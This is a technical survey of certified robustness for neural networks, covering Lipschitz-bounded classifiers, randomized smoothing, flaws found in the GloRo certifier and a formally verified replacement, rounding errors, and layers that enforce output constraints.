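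ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for radii of 0.14 and 1.

| Network | Parameters | Extra pictures | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 0.14 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 0.14 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

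Hu and colleagues say that LipNeXt beats earlier work by 3 percentage points at a radius of 0.14. But it leads the BRONet trained with extra images by only half a point, and it has 23 times as many parameters. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the design, because the networks differ in both size and training data. The better evidence for LipNeXt is that it keeps improving as it gets wider. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Making it deeper than 64 layers didn't help.

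The model trained for a radius of 1 misclassifies 59 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures. Its wrong predictions also come with certificates, because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. Researchers have the correct labels, so they can exclude wrong predictions from the certified score, but someone using the classifier on a new picture sees only a class and a radius.

### How small the radii are

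A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Brightening all of them by one level out of 255, far too little to notice, is a change of length 0.22, which exceeds the radius of 0.14. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which exceeds every radius in the tables. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 1 allows an attacker who spreads the change evenly to alter each value by only about two thirds of a level.

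Outside the radius, the prediction may well stay the same, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. These guarantees therefore cover carefully designed, nearly invisible attacks, but not a sticker on a road sign or a change in the weather.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier without limiting its layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

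(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Ψ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over the noise makes Ψ⁻¹ of each class's probability (1/σ)-Lipschitz, however abruptly the original classifier's output changes.

Smoothing has to estimate the probabilities from samples, which makes it slow and leaves a small chance of error. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying one picture takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, and the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1 per cent. Most published tests therefore use no more than 1,000 pictures. A radius of 1 is standard for smoothing on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues compare their results at that radius only with another Lipschitz network, so they don't show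 whether smoothing or a Lipschitz network is more accurate.

The difference in speed matters most for systems that must respond immediately. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The Lipschitz bound limits the total change in all the pixels' scores, so an attacker must divide that change among them. If an attack has size at most ε, the squared radii of the pixels whose labels it changes can add up to at most ε². Adding the squared radii, smallest first, until the next one would push the total above ε² gives the largest number of pixels that any such attack could change.

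For example, if four pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 and ε is 0.35, an attack can change at most three of them. The true number may be lower, since the bound may allow score changes that no attack can produce. The method certifies a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image in under 0.1 seconds, and Massena and colleagues found it about 600 times as fast as smoothing, with comparable certificates.

### Robustness without a certificate

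Adversarial training produces the highest robustness scores among methods that don't prove robustness. For each training picture, the program searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered picture. Brau and colleagues report that the record on CIFAR-10 is 74 per cent correct under attack, by a network trained on 300 million generated pictures. The researchers who set the record predicted that robustness would level off at about 90 per cent, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as they had used.

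This record of 74 per cent is lower than LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent, but the attacks in the test can change the image much more. The standard test lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, which can add up to a distance of 1.74, about 12 times the radius in LipNeXt's result. However, the record applies only to the attacks that researchers tried, and better attacks have broken many earlier defences. No new attack within the stated radius can lower a certified score, provided that the program computes the certificates correctly.

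## A network that certifies its own predictions, and the errors found in its certifier

The best-documented failure of a program that computes certificates involves GloRo, the design that adds an extra class for predictions it can't certify. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proved that the design is sound, but the code they released could certify predictions that were not robust at all. (Leino also led the work on the layer that reorders collision-avoidance advice.)

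### The abstain score

A GloRo network first computes an ordinary score yᵢ for each class. Let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kᵢⱼ be an upper bound on how fast the gap between the scores of j and i can change as the input changes. A change of length ε can close that gap by at most Kᵢⱼε. The network then adds one more output, the abstain score:

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + Kᵢⱼε among the classes i other than j.

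If yⱼ is higher than the abstain score, no other class can score as high as class j within distance ε of the input, so the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network abstains. This is the margin certificate with a separate sensitivity bound, Kᵢⱼ, for each pair of classes. The program computes Kᵢⱼ by multiplying the norms (largest singular values) of all the weight matrices except the last, then multiplying the result by the length of the difference between rows i and j of the last matrix.

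Suppose a network gives a picture scores of 4.0 for "cat", 2.8 for "dog" and 2.5 for "truck", and the bounds are 2 for the gap between cat and dog and 6 for the gap between cat and truck. With ε = 0.2, the dog score could gain 0.4 on the cat score, and the truck score could gain 1.2. The abstain score is the larger of 3.2 and 3.7, which is below 4.0, so the network certifies "cat". With ε = 0.3, the two values are 3.4 and 4.3, so the network abstains because of the truck score, even though "dog" is the runner-up. The network can certify this prediction at any radius below 0.25.

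The network may abstain on an input, but it never gives different classes to two inputs at most 2ε apart, because the certified regions around inputs of different classes can't overlap. This holds for any weights, provided the Kᵢⱼ are true upper bounds.

### Training and the results of 2021

"Abstain" is never the correct label, so ordinary training penalises the network unless its prediction is both correct and certified. This pushes the network to be less sensitive as well as more accurate. Leino and colleagues got somewhat better results from a loss with two terms, one for wrong predictions and one for how much the abstain score changes the output.

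Leino and colleagues proved that if local bounds, computed around each input, certify a finite set of inputs, then another function exists that certifies the same inputs with a single bound for the whole input space. Many researchers had preferred local bounds because they expected a global bound to be too loose. Certified inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, so a score that rises steadily with distance from the boundary halfway between them is enough. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a function.

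The table gives their results as percentages. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The last three columns show certified robust accuracy. "Earlier methods" excludes smoothing, whose certificates have a small chance of being false.

| Test | Radius | GloRo, clean | GloRo | Best of two earlier methods | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 97.4 |
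| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0 | 62.8 | 47.9 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 16.9 |

These were records for exact certificates in 2021, but BRONet and LipNeXt have since far surpassed the CIFAR-10 result. GloRo's speed was at least as important. It certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took more than ten hours.

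Training with the bound also kept the bound fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 it was 15.8, and a search for sensitive inputs showed that the true constant was at least 11.0. With a bound of 11.0, certified accuracy would have been about 64 per cent instead of 58.

### Three flaws in the code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways in which the released code issued false certificates. They reported two to its developers as bugs and attributed the third to computer arithmetic.

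One bug affected networks with small weights. To estimate a matrix's norm, the code repeatedly rescaled a vector to length 1, adding a tiny constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When the vector's length was much smaller than that constant, the rescaled vector was too short and the estimated norm was too low. In a toy network the error was about 6 per cent, but it can be far larger.

The other bug occurred when classes tied for the highest score. The abstain score should leave out only the winning class, but the code left out every class that tied with it. If all the scores were equal, no classes remained, so the abstain score became minus infinity and the code certified the prediction at every radius. Such an input lies exactly on a boundary between classes, so its true radius is zero. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that someone who knows the weights can find inputs like this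 for all three image classifiers they studied.

The third flaw was that the computed bound rounded to exactly zero when the weights were extremely small. A bound of zero means that no change to the input can affect the scores, so the code again certified everything.

To show how much damage the small-weight bug could do, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with no protection against attacks. They then rescaled its weights in a way that barely changed its behaviour or its true sensitivity. The code reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures were classified correctly and certified at a radius of 1.58. But for 8,682 of the pictures it had certified, Tobler and colleagues found a change within that radius that altered the prediction. At most 13 per cent of the predictions can really have been robust. (Brau and colleagues write that the share with adversarial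 examples was even greater than 98.42 per cent, which is a mistake.)

The reported figure should have looked suspicious, since GloRo's own record at this radius was 62.8 per cent. But an attacker could aim for a lower, believable figure, publish the network online, advertise it as robust, and invite users to confirm this with the standard tool.

### Estimating a norm from below and from above

Fixing the bugs would not have been enough, because the code used power iteration to estimate the norm of each matrix M. This method starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, which turns it towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches v. M stretches no vector by more than its norm, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

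Underestimating a layer's norm makes the certified radii too large, and the errors multiply across layers. If the estimates for ten layers are each 1 per cent too low, the radius is about 11 per cent too large. Leino and colleagues wrote that the method must run to convergence before the network issues certificates, but the method gives no guarantee after any finite number of steps. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the most stretched direction, the estimate may never reach the norm.

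Gram iteration approaches the norm from the other side. It uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be lower than the largest one. At each step the method replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After n steps it takes the Frobenius norm and then n square roots, which gives

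(σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p = 2ⁿ⁺¹,

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the original matrix. As p grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum, and the result falls towards it.

For example, suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and the perpendicular direction by 2, so its norm is 3. Power iteration starts from a vector halfway between the two directions.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
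|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.550 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proved that every step of Gram iteration gives an upper bound, so a program can stop at any step and still have a valid bound. In their tests, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each step of Gram iteration takes more computation, though, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

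Power iteration is still reasonable to use during training, because an underestimate does no harm there if the developer computes a sound bound afterwards.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each part of a program must do, and Dafny accepts the program only if it can prove that the code does it. The main requirement is that the certifier approves an output y at radius ε only if, for every input x that produces y, the network gives the same top class to every input within ε of x.

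The program has two stages. The first runs once per network and uses Gram iteration to compute the bounds Kᵢⱼ. The second runs for every prediction and checks that the score of the top class j exceeds the score of each other class i by more than Kᵢⱼε. It needs only the scores, not the input, and takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing text. If two classes tie for the top score, the difference is zero, so the check fails even at ε = 0.

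The certifier does all its arithmetic in exact fractions, which avoids unintended rounding. Repeated multiplication can make these fractions very long, so the certifier cuts each matrix entry to 16 decimal places after every Gram step. It then bounds the norm of what it cut off and adds that bound back, so the result remains an upper bound. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for the root of x with (r + x/r)/2. This average is never below the true root, so stopping early still gives an upper bound.

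The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices and vectors, including that a matrix's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its operator norm. A computer checks the rest of the certifier's logic.

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with GloRo's method, discarded the abstain output, and certified the full test sets. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The two columns of certified robust accuracy show results from the verified certifier and the original code on the same networks.

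| Test | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Radius | Clean | Verified | Original code | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 1,024 | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.40 | 95.41 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 12 | 1,664 | 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.54 | 79.57 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1,536 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 35.95 | 36.17 | 19 hours |

The verified certifier performs almost as well as the flawed one, which suggests that the flaws had little effect on results for honestly trained networks. The MNIST bounds can't be very loose, because the certifier rejected 4.3 per cent of the test pictures and attacks changed the prediction on about 2.5 per cent.

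The poor CIFAR-10 result is mostly due to the type of network. The certifier handles only dense layers, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, with ReLU activations and no bias terms (the b in Ax + b). The best unverified result on CIFAR-10 at the time was 78.1 per cent. Tobler and colleagues expect that adding bias terms would be easy and that supporting convolutions may be possible.

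### The network still rounds

The Dafny proof describes a network that computes with real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The certifier usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that the overestimate isn't always large enough to offset the rounding errors.

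For each of the three networks, Murray found 30 inputs with false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around ordinary test pictures found none at the radii in the table. When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors about a million times, the MNIST network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9 per cent of those issued.

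A larger sensitivity bound can't solve this. Rounding can make the output jump between two inputs however close they are, so no Lipschitz constant describes the network as it actually runs. Murray therefore keeps the bound for the ideal network and demands a larger lead:

lead over class i > Kᵢⱼε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds how far rounding can have moved the lead at the certified input, and E₂ bounds this for every other input within ε. Accounting for both lowers certified robust accuracy only from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent on MNIST, but from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent on CIFAR-10. If the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures its actual rounding errors, the CIFAR-10 figure rises to 27.52 per cent.

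The new certifier also runs the slowest part of Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on the rounding error. This cuts the time needed to compute the CIFAR-10 network's bounds from hours to 19.5 seconds.

The mathematics has a machine-checked proof, but the program is ordinary Python. Murray, who developed both with the help of AI, tested the program against the Dafny certifier's outputs and the known false certificates, and it passed, but the program still lacks the protection against coding errors that was the main reason for using Dafny. The proof also assumes standard arithmetic, so it doesn't cover attacks that exploit unusual features of the system the network runs on.

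### Checking many certifiers automatically

Proving by hand that a certifier is sound takes an expert, and each new method needs a new proof. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) automate these proofs for a different family of certifiers, which work through a network and compute limits on the value of every neuron. Such a certifier is sound if the limits always contain the true value.

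DeepPoly, a widely used certifier, has a rule for a ReLU whose input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The rule bounds the output between 0 and u(x − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper bound is 0.75x + 0.75, which is never below the ReLU's output, max(0, x), in that range. To trust the rule, a user needs to know that the bounds hold for every negative l and positive u.

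Singh and colleagues have the designer write these rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, in which DeepPoly takes 20 lines. Their tool, ProveSound, then uses a standard logic solver to search for values that break a rule. A certifier has to work on networks of any shape, so ProveSound builds a symbolic network that stands for every piece of a network to which a rule could apply. A single proof then covers networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters per layer.

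ProveSound checks a certifier's mathematical rules, but not the software that carries them out. The libraries that implement these certifiers are large, and Singh and colleagues consider tools such as Dafny unsuitable for them. A check like ProveSound's would have missed all three flaws in GloRo's code, because GloRo's mathematics was correct.

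## Training and combining guaranteed layers

A guarantee built into a layer holds however the network is trained. But training adjusts the backbone using errors measured after the guaranteed layer, so the layer affects what the backbone learns.

### How projection deletes part of the gradient

Suppose the sum of two outputs must be at most 10, and a layer enforces this limit by orthogonal projection. If the backbone returns (8, 6), the layer subtracts 2 from each output and returns (6, 4). It also returns (6, 4) for (9, 7) and for every other raw output that exceeds the limit and lies on the same line perpendicular to the boundary.

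Now suppose the right answer is (4, 3). With half the squared distance as the training error, the gradient at the layer's output is (2, 1), so both outputs should fall. To pass this gradient back to the backbone, training multiplies it by the derivative of the projection,

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²,

where a = (1, 1) points straight out of the feasible set. The multiplication deletes the part of the gradient along a, which is (1.5, 1.5), and leaves (0.5, −0.5). Training then changes how the total is split but not the total itself. Once the layer returns (5.5, 4.5), nothing is left of the gradient and learning stalls, with a total of 10 instead of 7.

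At a corner of the feasible set, the whole gradient can be zero. If each output has a maximum of 1 and the backbone returns (3, 2), the layer returns (1, 1), and small changes to the backbone's output don't change the layer's output.

The deletion is harmless if the right answer lies on the same face of the feasible set as the current output, because the output then only has to move along that face. Examples also share weights, so training on one may bring another's raw output back inside the limits. The risk is greatest early in training, when many raw outputs are far outside.

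Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026), in *Only Project Once*, produced a stall of this kind on a toy problem with two equality constraints. Gradients were about four orders of magnitude smaller when they evaluated the objective at the corrected output instead of the raw output, and the network stayed close to its starting point. Another network trained normally when they used the raw output for the first half of training and the corrected output for the second half. They hypothesize that the deleted gradient causes the stall, and this last run supports that explanation. They suspect that some other designs avoid the problem because they enforce their constraints fully only late in training.

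### Soft-radial projection

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* offers a layer that never gives two raw outputs the same answer. The designer picks an anchor u₀ strictly inside a convex feasible set. For a raw output u outside the set, let q be the point where the straight line from u₀ to u crosses the boundary. For a raw output inside, let q = u. The layer returns

u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²) · (q − u₀),

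where r rises smoothly from a positive number towards 1 but never reaches it. The result is always strictly inside the set. For linear limits, a short formula gives q.

The table shows a single output that must lie between −1 and 1, with the anchor at 0 and r(ρ) = 0.5 + 0.5ρ/(ρ + 1). The slope is the factor by which the layer multiplies the gradient.

| Raw output | Orthogonal projection | Slope | Soft-radial projection | Slope |
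|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.556 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.9994 | 0.00004 |

The paper proves that the layer's derivative is an invertible matrix wherever it exists, which is almost everywhere, so no direction of the gradient vanishes completely. It also proves that networks with this layer can approximate any continuous function that obeys the limits. But a slope of 0.00004 is still close to zero, so a backbone that starts far outside the set could still learn very slowly.

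The layer also changes outputs that were already permitted, such as 0.8 in the table, so it is unsuitable for a network trained without it. If the best answer lies on the boundary, the network can only approach that answer by making its raw output ever larger.

The paper tests the layer on two tasks. In the first, a network divides money among 11 assets, with at most 25 per cent in each, to maximise the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability, here after trading costs). In the second, a network distributes cars over 150 city zones, with at most 10 per cent of the fleet in each. The figures are averages over five runs.

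| Layer | Sharpe ratio | Time | Ride demand served | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 0.44 | 5.8 ms | 72% | 10.7 ms |
| DC3, adapted | 0.25 | 8.4 ms | 84% | 17.2 ms |
| HardNet, adapted | 0.46 | 6.9 ms | 84% | 13.6 ms |
| Hard radial (stops at q) | 0.60 | 0.7 ms | 84% | 0.8 ms |
| Soft-radial | 0.70 | 0.8 ms | 84% | 0.9 ms |

The results only partly support the gradient explanation. The hard radial layer also removes a direction of the gradient, yet it matched the soft one on ride-sharing. In the portfolio test, the soft layer led to about a third as much trading as the hard one. It pulls every portfolio towards the anchor, which probably reduces trading, so some of its advantage may come from less trading rather than better gradients. The clearest result is that both radial layers were much faster than the alternatives.

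### Adding the layer after training

A developer can avoid the gradient problem by training the backbone alone and attaching the layer afterwards. The guarantee is the same, but the outputs may be worse. *Pinet* gives an example with the limit y ≤ x and a cost that has two valleys. Ignoring the limit, the lowest point is at y = x + 2. Projecting that answer gives y = x, which lies between the valleys, although the best permitted answer is y = x − 2. A linear cost is worse, because training without limits can push the raw output towards infinity.

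Aebersold and colleagues compared the two approaches on six artificial problems whose lowest possible objective value is zero. A network trained with penalties and corrected only afterwards averaged 3.32, compared with 0.01 for their own method, which uses the same correction. But one problem accounts for nearly all of that difference, and late correction scored below 0.3 on the other five. Late correction also did clearly worse on an aircraft design task, scoring −2.6 against −3.8 (lower is better), although every design from both methods met the limits.

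Their method, PAL, is a compromise that applies one correction step during training and up to ten in use. After the training step, it measures how much each constraint is still violated and uses the result to set that constraint's penalty weight. The training error combines the raw output's objective value with a weighted penalty for each violation, and gradients don't pass through the correction. With their usual settings and a target of 0.0001, a remaining violation of 0.001 raises a constraint's weight by 0.01, and one of 0.00001 lowers it by the same amount. The backbone therefore learns to satisfy the constraints that one step can't repair.

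On one aircraft example, PAL needed 4.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, while three methods that train through repeated corrections ran out of memory. On a power-grid problem, it trained 2.5 times as fast as DC3 and had smaller violations. Like other iterative layers, PAL can still produce outputs that violate the limits. On a city-planning task, 98 per cent of its outputs met them.

Training through the layer probably matters most when the layer often makes large changes to the output. This may be why it helped with Yun and colleagues' drone, whose target path left the safe region, but not with Leino and colleagues' reordering layer, which never had to change the advice in the ACAS Xu accuracy tests.

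### SMLE: a guarantee that training has to reach

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, take a different approach to specifications of the form "if the input meets P, the output meets Q". Their design makes the network easy to verify and leaves it to training to find weights that pass. It has three parts:

1. The backbone turns the input x into a short list of numbers z.
2. Two much simpler networks compute a lower and an upper bound for each number from x, and the layer clips z to these bounds.
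3. A linear layer turns the clipped z into the output.

The verifier searches for an input that meets P and a z within the bounds for that input that together would make the output violate Q. If there is no such pair, the specification holds. The search does not involve the backbone, so when the bounds, P and Q are all linear, it takes polynomial time however large the backbone is. The check is sound but can raise false alarms, because the backbone might never produce the z that the search found.

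For example, suppose the output must not exceed 5 when x is between 0 and 1. A single variable z lies between 0 and 2 + x, and the output is 2z + 1. The search finds a violation at x = 1 and z = 3, where the output is 7. Training then makes the smallest change to the output layer's two weights that brings the output at this point within the limit. The new output is 1.4z + 0.8, which is exactly 5 at z = 3, and another search finds no violation.

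SMLE makes one such repair after every ordinary training step. At the end, it repeats the search and repair until no counterexample remains or it reaches a limit on attempts, in which case there is no guarantee. ART's proof depends on all the network's weights, but SMLE's check doesn't use the backbone's weights, so a developer could keep training the backbone afterwards as long as the bounds and the output layer stay fixed.

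Francobaldi and Lombardi tested linear limits on artificial data and on 25 time series, where the limits prevented implausible jumps between consecutive forecasts. They also tested rules that forbid certain pairs of labels on five datasets. Every SMLE network they report met its guarantee, usually with slightly lower accuracy than the alternatives. Networks that were only trained on corrected labels violated the limits on more than half of the artificial test inputs in the worst cases. Correcting each label prediction with an exact solver also guaranteed the rules, but it took up to about 8,000 times as long as running a plain network, compared with about twice as long for SMLE.

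### SMiLE: properties that compare two inputs

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, extended the method to three properties that each compare the outputs for two inputs:

- Monotonicity: raising certain inputs never lowers the output.
- Robustness: changing every input by at most δ changes the output by at most ε.
- Fairness: changing only a protected attribute, such as race, changes the output by at most ε.

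The old training method failed here because, for two almost identical inputs, the search could select values of z at opposite ends of the bounds, and correcting this by changing only the output layer made the network nearly constant. The new method also trains the bounds. It adds the violation at the current counterexample to the training error, with a weight that grows as long as the violation persists. A final phase then makes the smallest changes it can to the weights of the bounds and the output layer until the search finds no more counterexamples. All the tested networks reached zero violation.

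The search may select the same input twice with two different values of z, so the bounds pass the check only if z can change the output by no more than ε at any given input. The backbone can therefore adjust the output of the simple bounding networks by no more than ε. For monotonicity, the permitted difference is zero, so the backbone can contribute nothing beyond the solver's tolerance. A designer could do just as well with a small network made monotonic by keeping its weights non-negative.

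The robustness test involved classifying handwritten digits from MNIST as zero or not zero. SMiLE certifies a prediction when the network's score is more than ε from the decision threshold. Francobaldi and colleagues compared SMiLE with CROWN-IBP, which trains with bounds around each training picture and then computes a separate certificate for every prediction. The table gives percentages for 1,000 test pictures, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

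| Change per pixel, δ | SMiLE: clean | SMiLE: certified | CROWN-IBP: clean | CROWN-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 0.05 | 97.9 | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| 0.10 | 95.9 | 90.6 | 99.6 | 99.0 |

SMiLE's certified accuracy at the largest δ is poor. About nine in ten MNIST digits are not zeros, so a program that always answered "not zero" would do about as well and would be perfectly robust. The bounds in this test were linear functions of the pixels, and by the argument above, those bounds alone determine the class of every certified prediction. SMiLE's advantage over CROWN-IBP is speed, since it classified and certified the test pictures in 0.03 seconds rather than 11.2 and trained in about two hours rather than four.

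The fairness results are better. On data about reoffending, law-school admissions and crime rates, SMiLE was more accurate than CertiFair, a method without guarantees for individual inputs, and usually produced outputs that depended less on race. The property still allows indirect discrimination, because other inputs, such as a person's neighbourhood, may carry information about race.

These networks were small. The largest backbone had six convolutional layers with at most 32 filters each, and everything ran on a laptop chip. A larger backbone wouldn't slow the search, but it probably wouldn't help much with properties that compare two inputs.

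### Layers as contracts

Many systems need more than one guarantee. To check a combination of layers, a designer can treat each layer as a contract that states an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output. Earlier layers must ensure that each assumption holds, and later layers must preserve any guarantee that the final output has to meet.

Suppose the outputs are shares of a budget, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. One layer applies ReLU, and the next divides each number by their sum. Division keeps the numbers non-negative but requires a positive sum, which ReLU doesn't guarantee. If the backbone returns (−1, −2), ReLU returns (0, 0), and the next layer divides zero by zero. Softmax avoids the problem because its denominator is always positive.

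The order of the layers matters too. Suppose one layer enforces y₁ ≥ 1, the next enforces y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0, and both use orthogonal projection. The raw output (0, 0) becomes (1, 0) and then (0.5, −0.5), which breaks the first rule. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0 layer leaves (0, 0) unchanged and the y₁ ≥ 1 layer then moves it to (1, 0), which breaks the second rule.

Projecting onto both rules at once gives (1, −1), the nearest output that satisfies both. Repeating the two projections also approaches this point, through (0.75, −0.75) and (0.875, −0.875), but never reaches it. Πnet avoids the conflict by treating all the constraints as one feasible set.

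Separate corrections are safe when the rules concern different outputs. In Πnet's motion-planning test, one network plans every vehicle's path, but the layer can correct each path separately because no constraint links two vehicles.

Layers applied in sequence are also safe if they all move the output towards the same anchor and the anchor satisfies all the rules. When the rules are convex, a point that obeys one of them continues to obey it all the way to the anchor. With the anchor (2, −3), the first layer moves (0, 0) to (1, −1.5), which satisfies both rules. The drawback is that the output moves farther than it would to reach the nearest permitted point.

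### Sensitivity after a correction

A designer may want to put an enforcement layer on a network with a known Lipschitz bound. If the layer projects orthogonally onto a fixed convex set, the bound survives. Let p and q be the points of the set nearest to u and v. Because p is the nearest point to u, the direction from p to u can't lean towards any other point of the set, so (u − p)ᵀ(q − p) ≤ 0. In the same way, (v − q)ᵀ(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two and rearranging gives

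‖p − q‖² ≤ (p − q)ᵀ(u − v) ≤ ‖p − q‖ · ‖u − v‖.

Therefore ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. The layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so by the product rule it leaves the network's Lipschitz bound unchanged. However, a certificate must use the margin between the corrected scores, which may be smaller than the original margin.

The proof fails if the set of allowed outputs changes with the input. For example, a backbone that always returns 0 has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but under the limit y ≥ 100x, its corrected output is max(0, 100x), which has a constant of 100. Limits from control barrier functions depend on the machine's state, so adding a safety layer can make a controller with low sensitivity much more sensitive. The designer also has to bound how fast the limits change.

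The proof also needs a convex set. If the output must stay outside a disc of radius 1, two raw outputs just to the left and right of the centre end up on opposite sides of the disc, almost 2 apart.

Corrections that aren't orthogonal can stretch distances even when the set is fixed and convex. In the earlier example with two nearly parallel limits, HardNet-Aff moves (1, 0) to (0, 100) and leaves (0, 0) unchanged, so two raw outputs 1 apart end up 100 apart.

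Hard radial projection has a similar weakness when the anchor is close to the boundary. Suppose the second output must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the anchor is (0, 0). The layer leaves (1, 0.01) unchanged but moves (1, 0.02) to (0.5, 0.01), which stretches the distance between them by a factor of 50. The soft-radial paper proves that, for raw outputs within distance R of the anchor, the hard layer's constant is at most 1 + R/d, where d is the anchor's distance from the boundary. A designer can therefore compute a valid bound by limiting R and choosing an anchor deep inside the set.

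### Promises about hidden layers

A guarantee on a hidden layer, such as a ReLU's guarantee of nonnegative values, usually does little to limit the final output, because later layers can transform those values in almost any way. SMiLE can turn limits on hidden values into a guarantee about the output because only a linear layer follows. The verifier includes that layer's weights, so retraining the layer would invalidate the guarantee.

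Some guarantees still hold when more layers follow, if those layers meet certain conditions. If the later layers' Lipschitz constants are known, multiplying them by the earlier layer's Lipschitz bound gives a bound for the combined layers. Monotonicity still holds if every later layer preserves order.

If a layer is invariant to certain changes in its input, meaning that they don't affect its output, any layers added after it preserve that invariance. For example, if the first layer rounds temperatures to the nearest degree, the rest of the network receives the same number for 20.1 and 20.3, so its output must be the same for both. This holds for any weights, as long as no other connection carries the unrounded temperature past the first layer.

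## Guarantees proved for exact arithmetic on machines that round

The proofs behind guaranteed layers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. Even a certifier that computes in exact fractions, like the one in Dafny, proves guarantees only for a network that never rounds. Rounding errors are usually tiny, but someone who chooses the weights can make them large.

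### How the order of additions changes a sum

A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of two. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, and the 64-bit format keeps 53. The 64-bit format can therefore represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵), but only every second one just above that. When a result falls between two representable numbers, the computer rounds it to the nearer one, or, in a tie, to the one whose last binary digit is zero.

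Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, so floating-point addition is not associative. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds to 2⁵³, so (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. A single neuron may add up thousands of products, and there are 34,459,425 ways to add even ten numbers two at a time.

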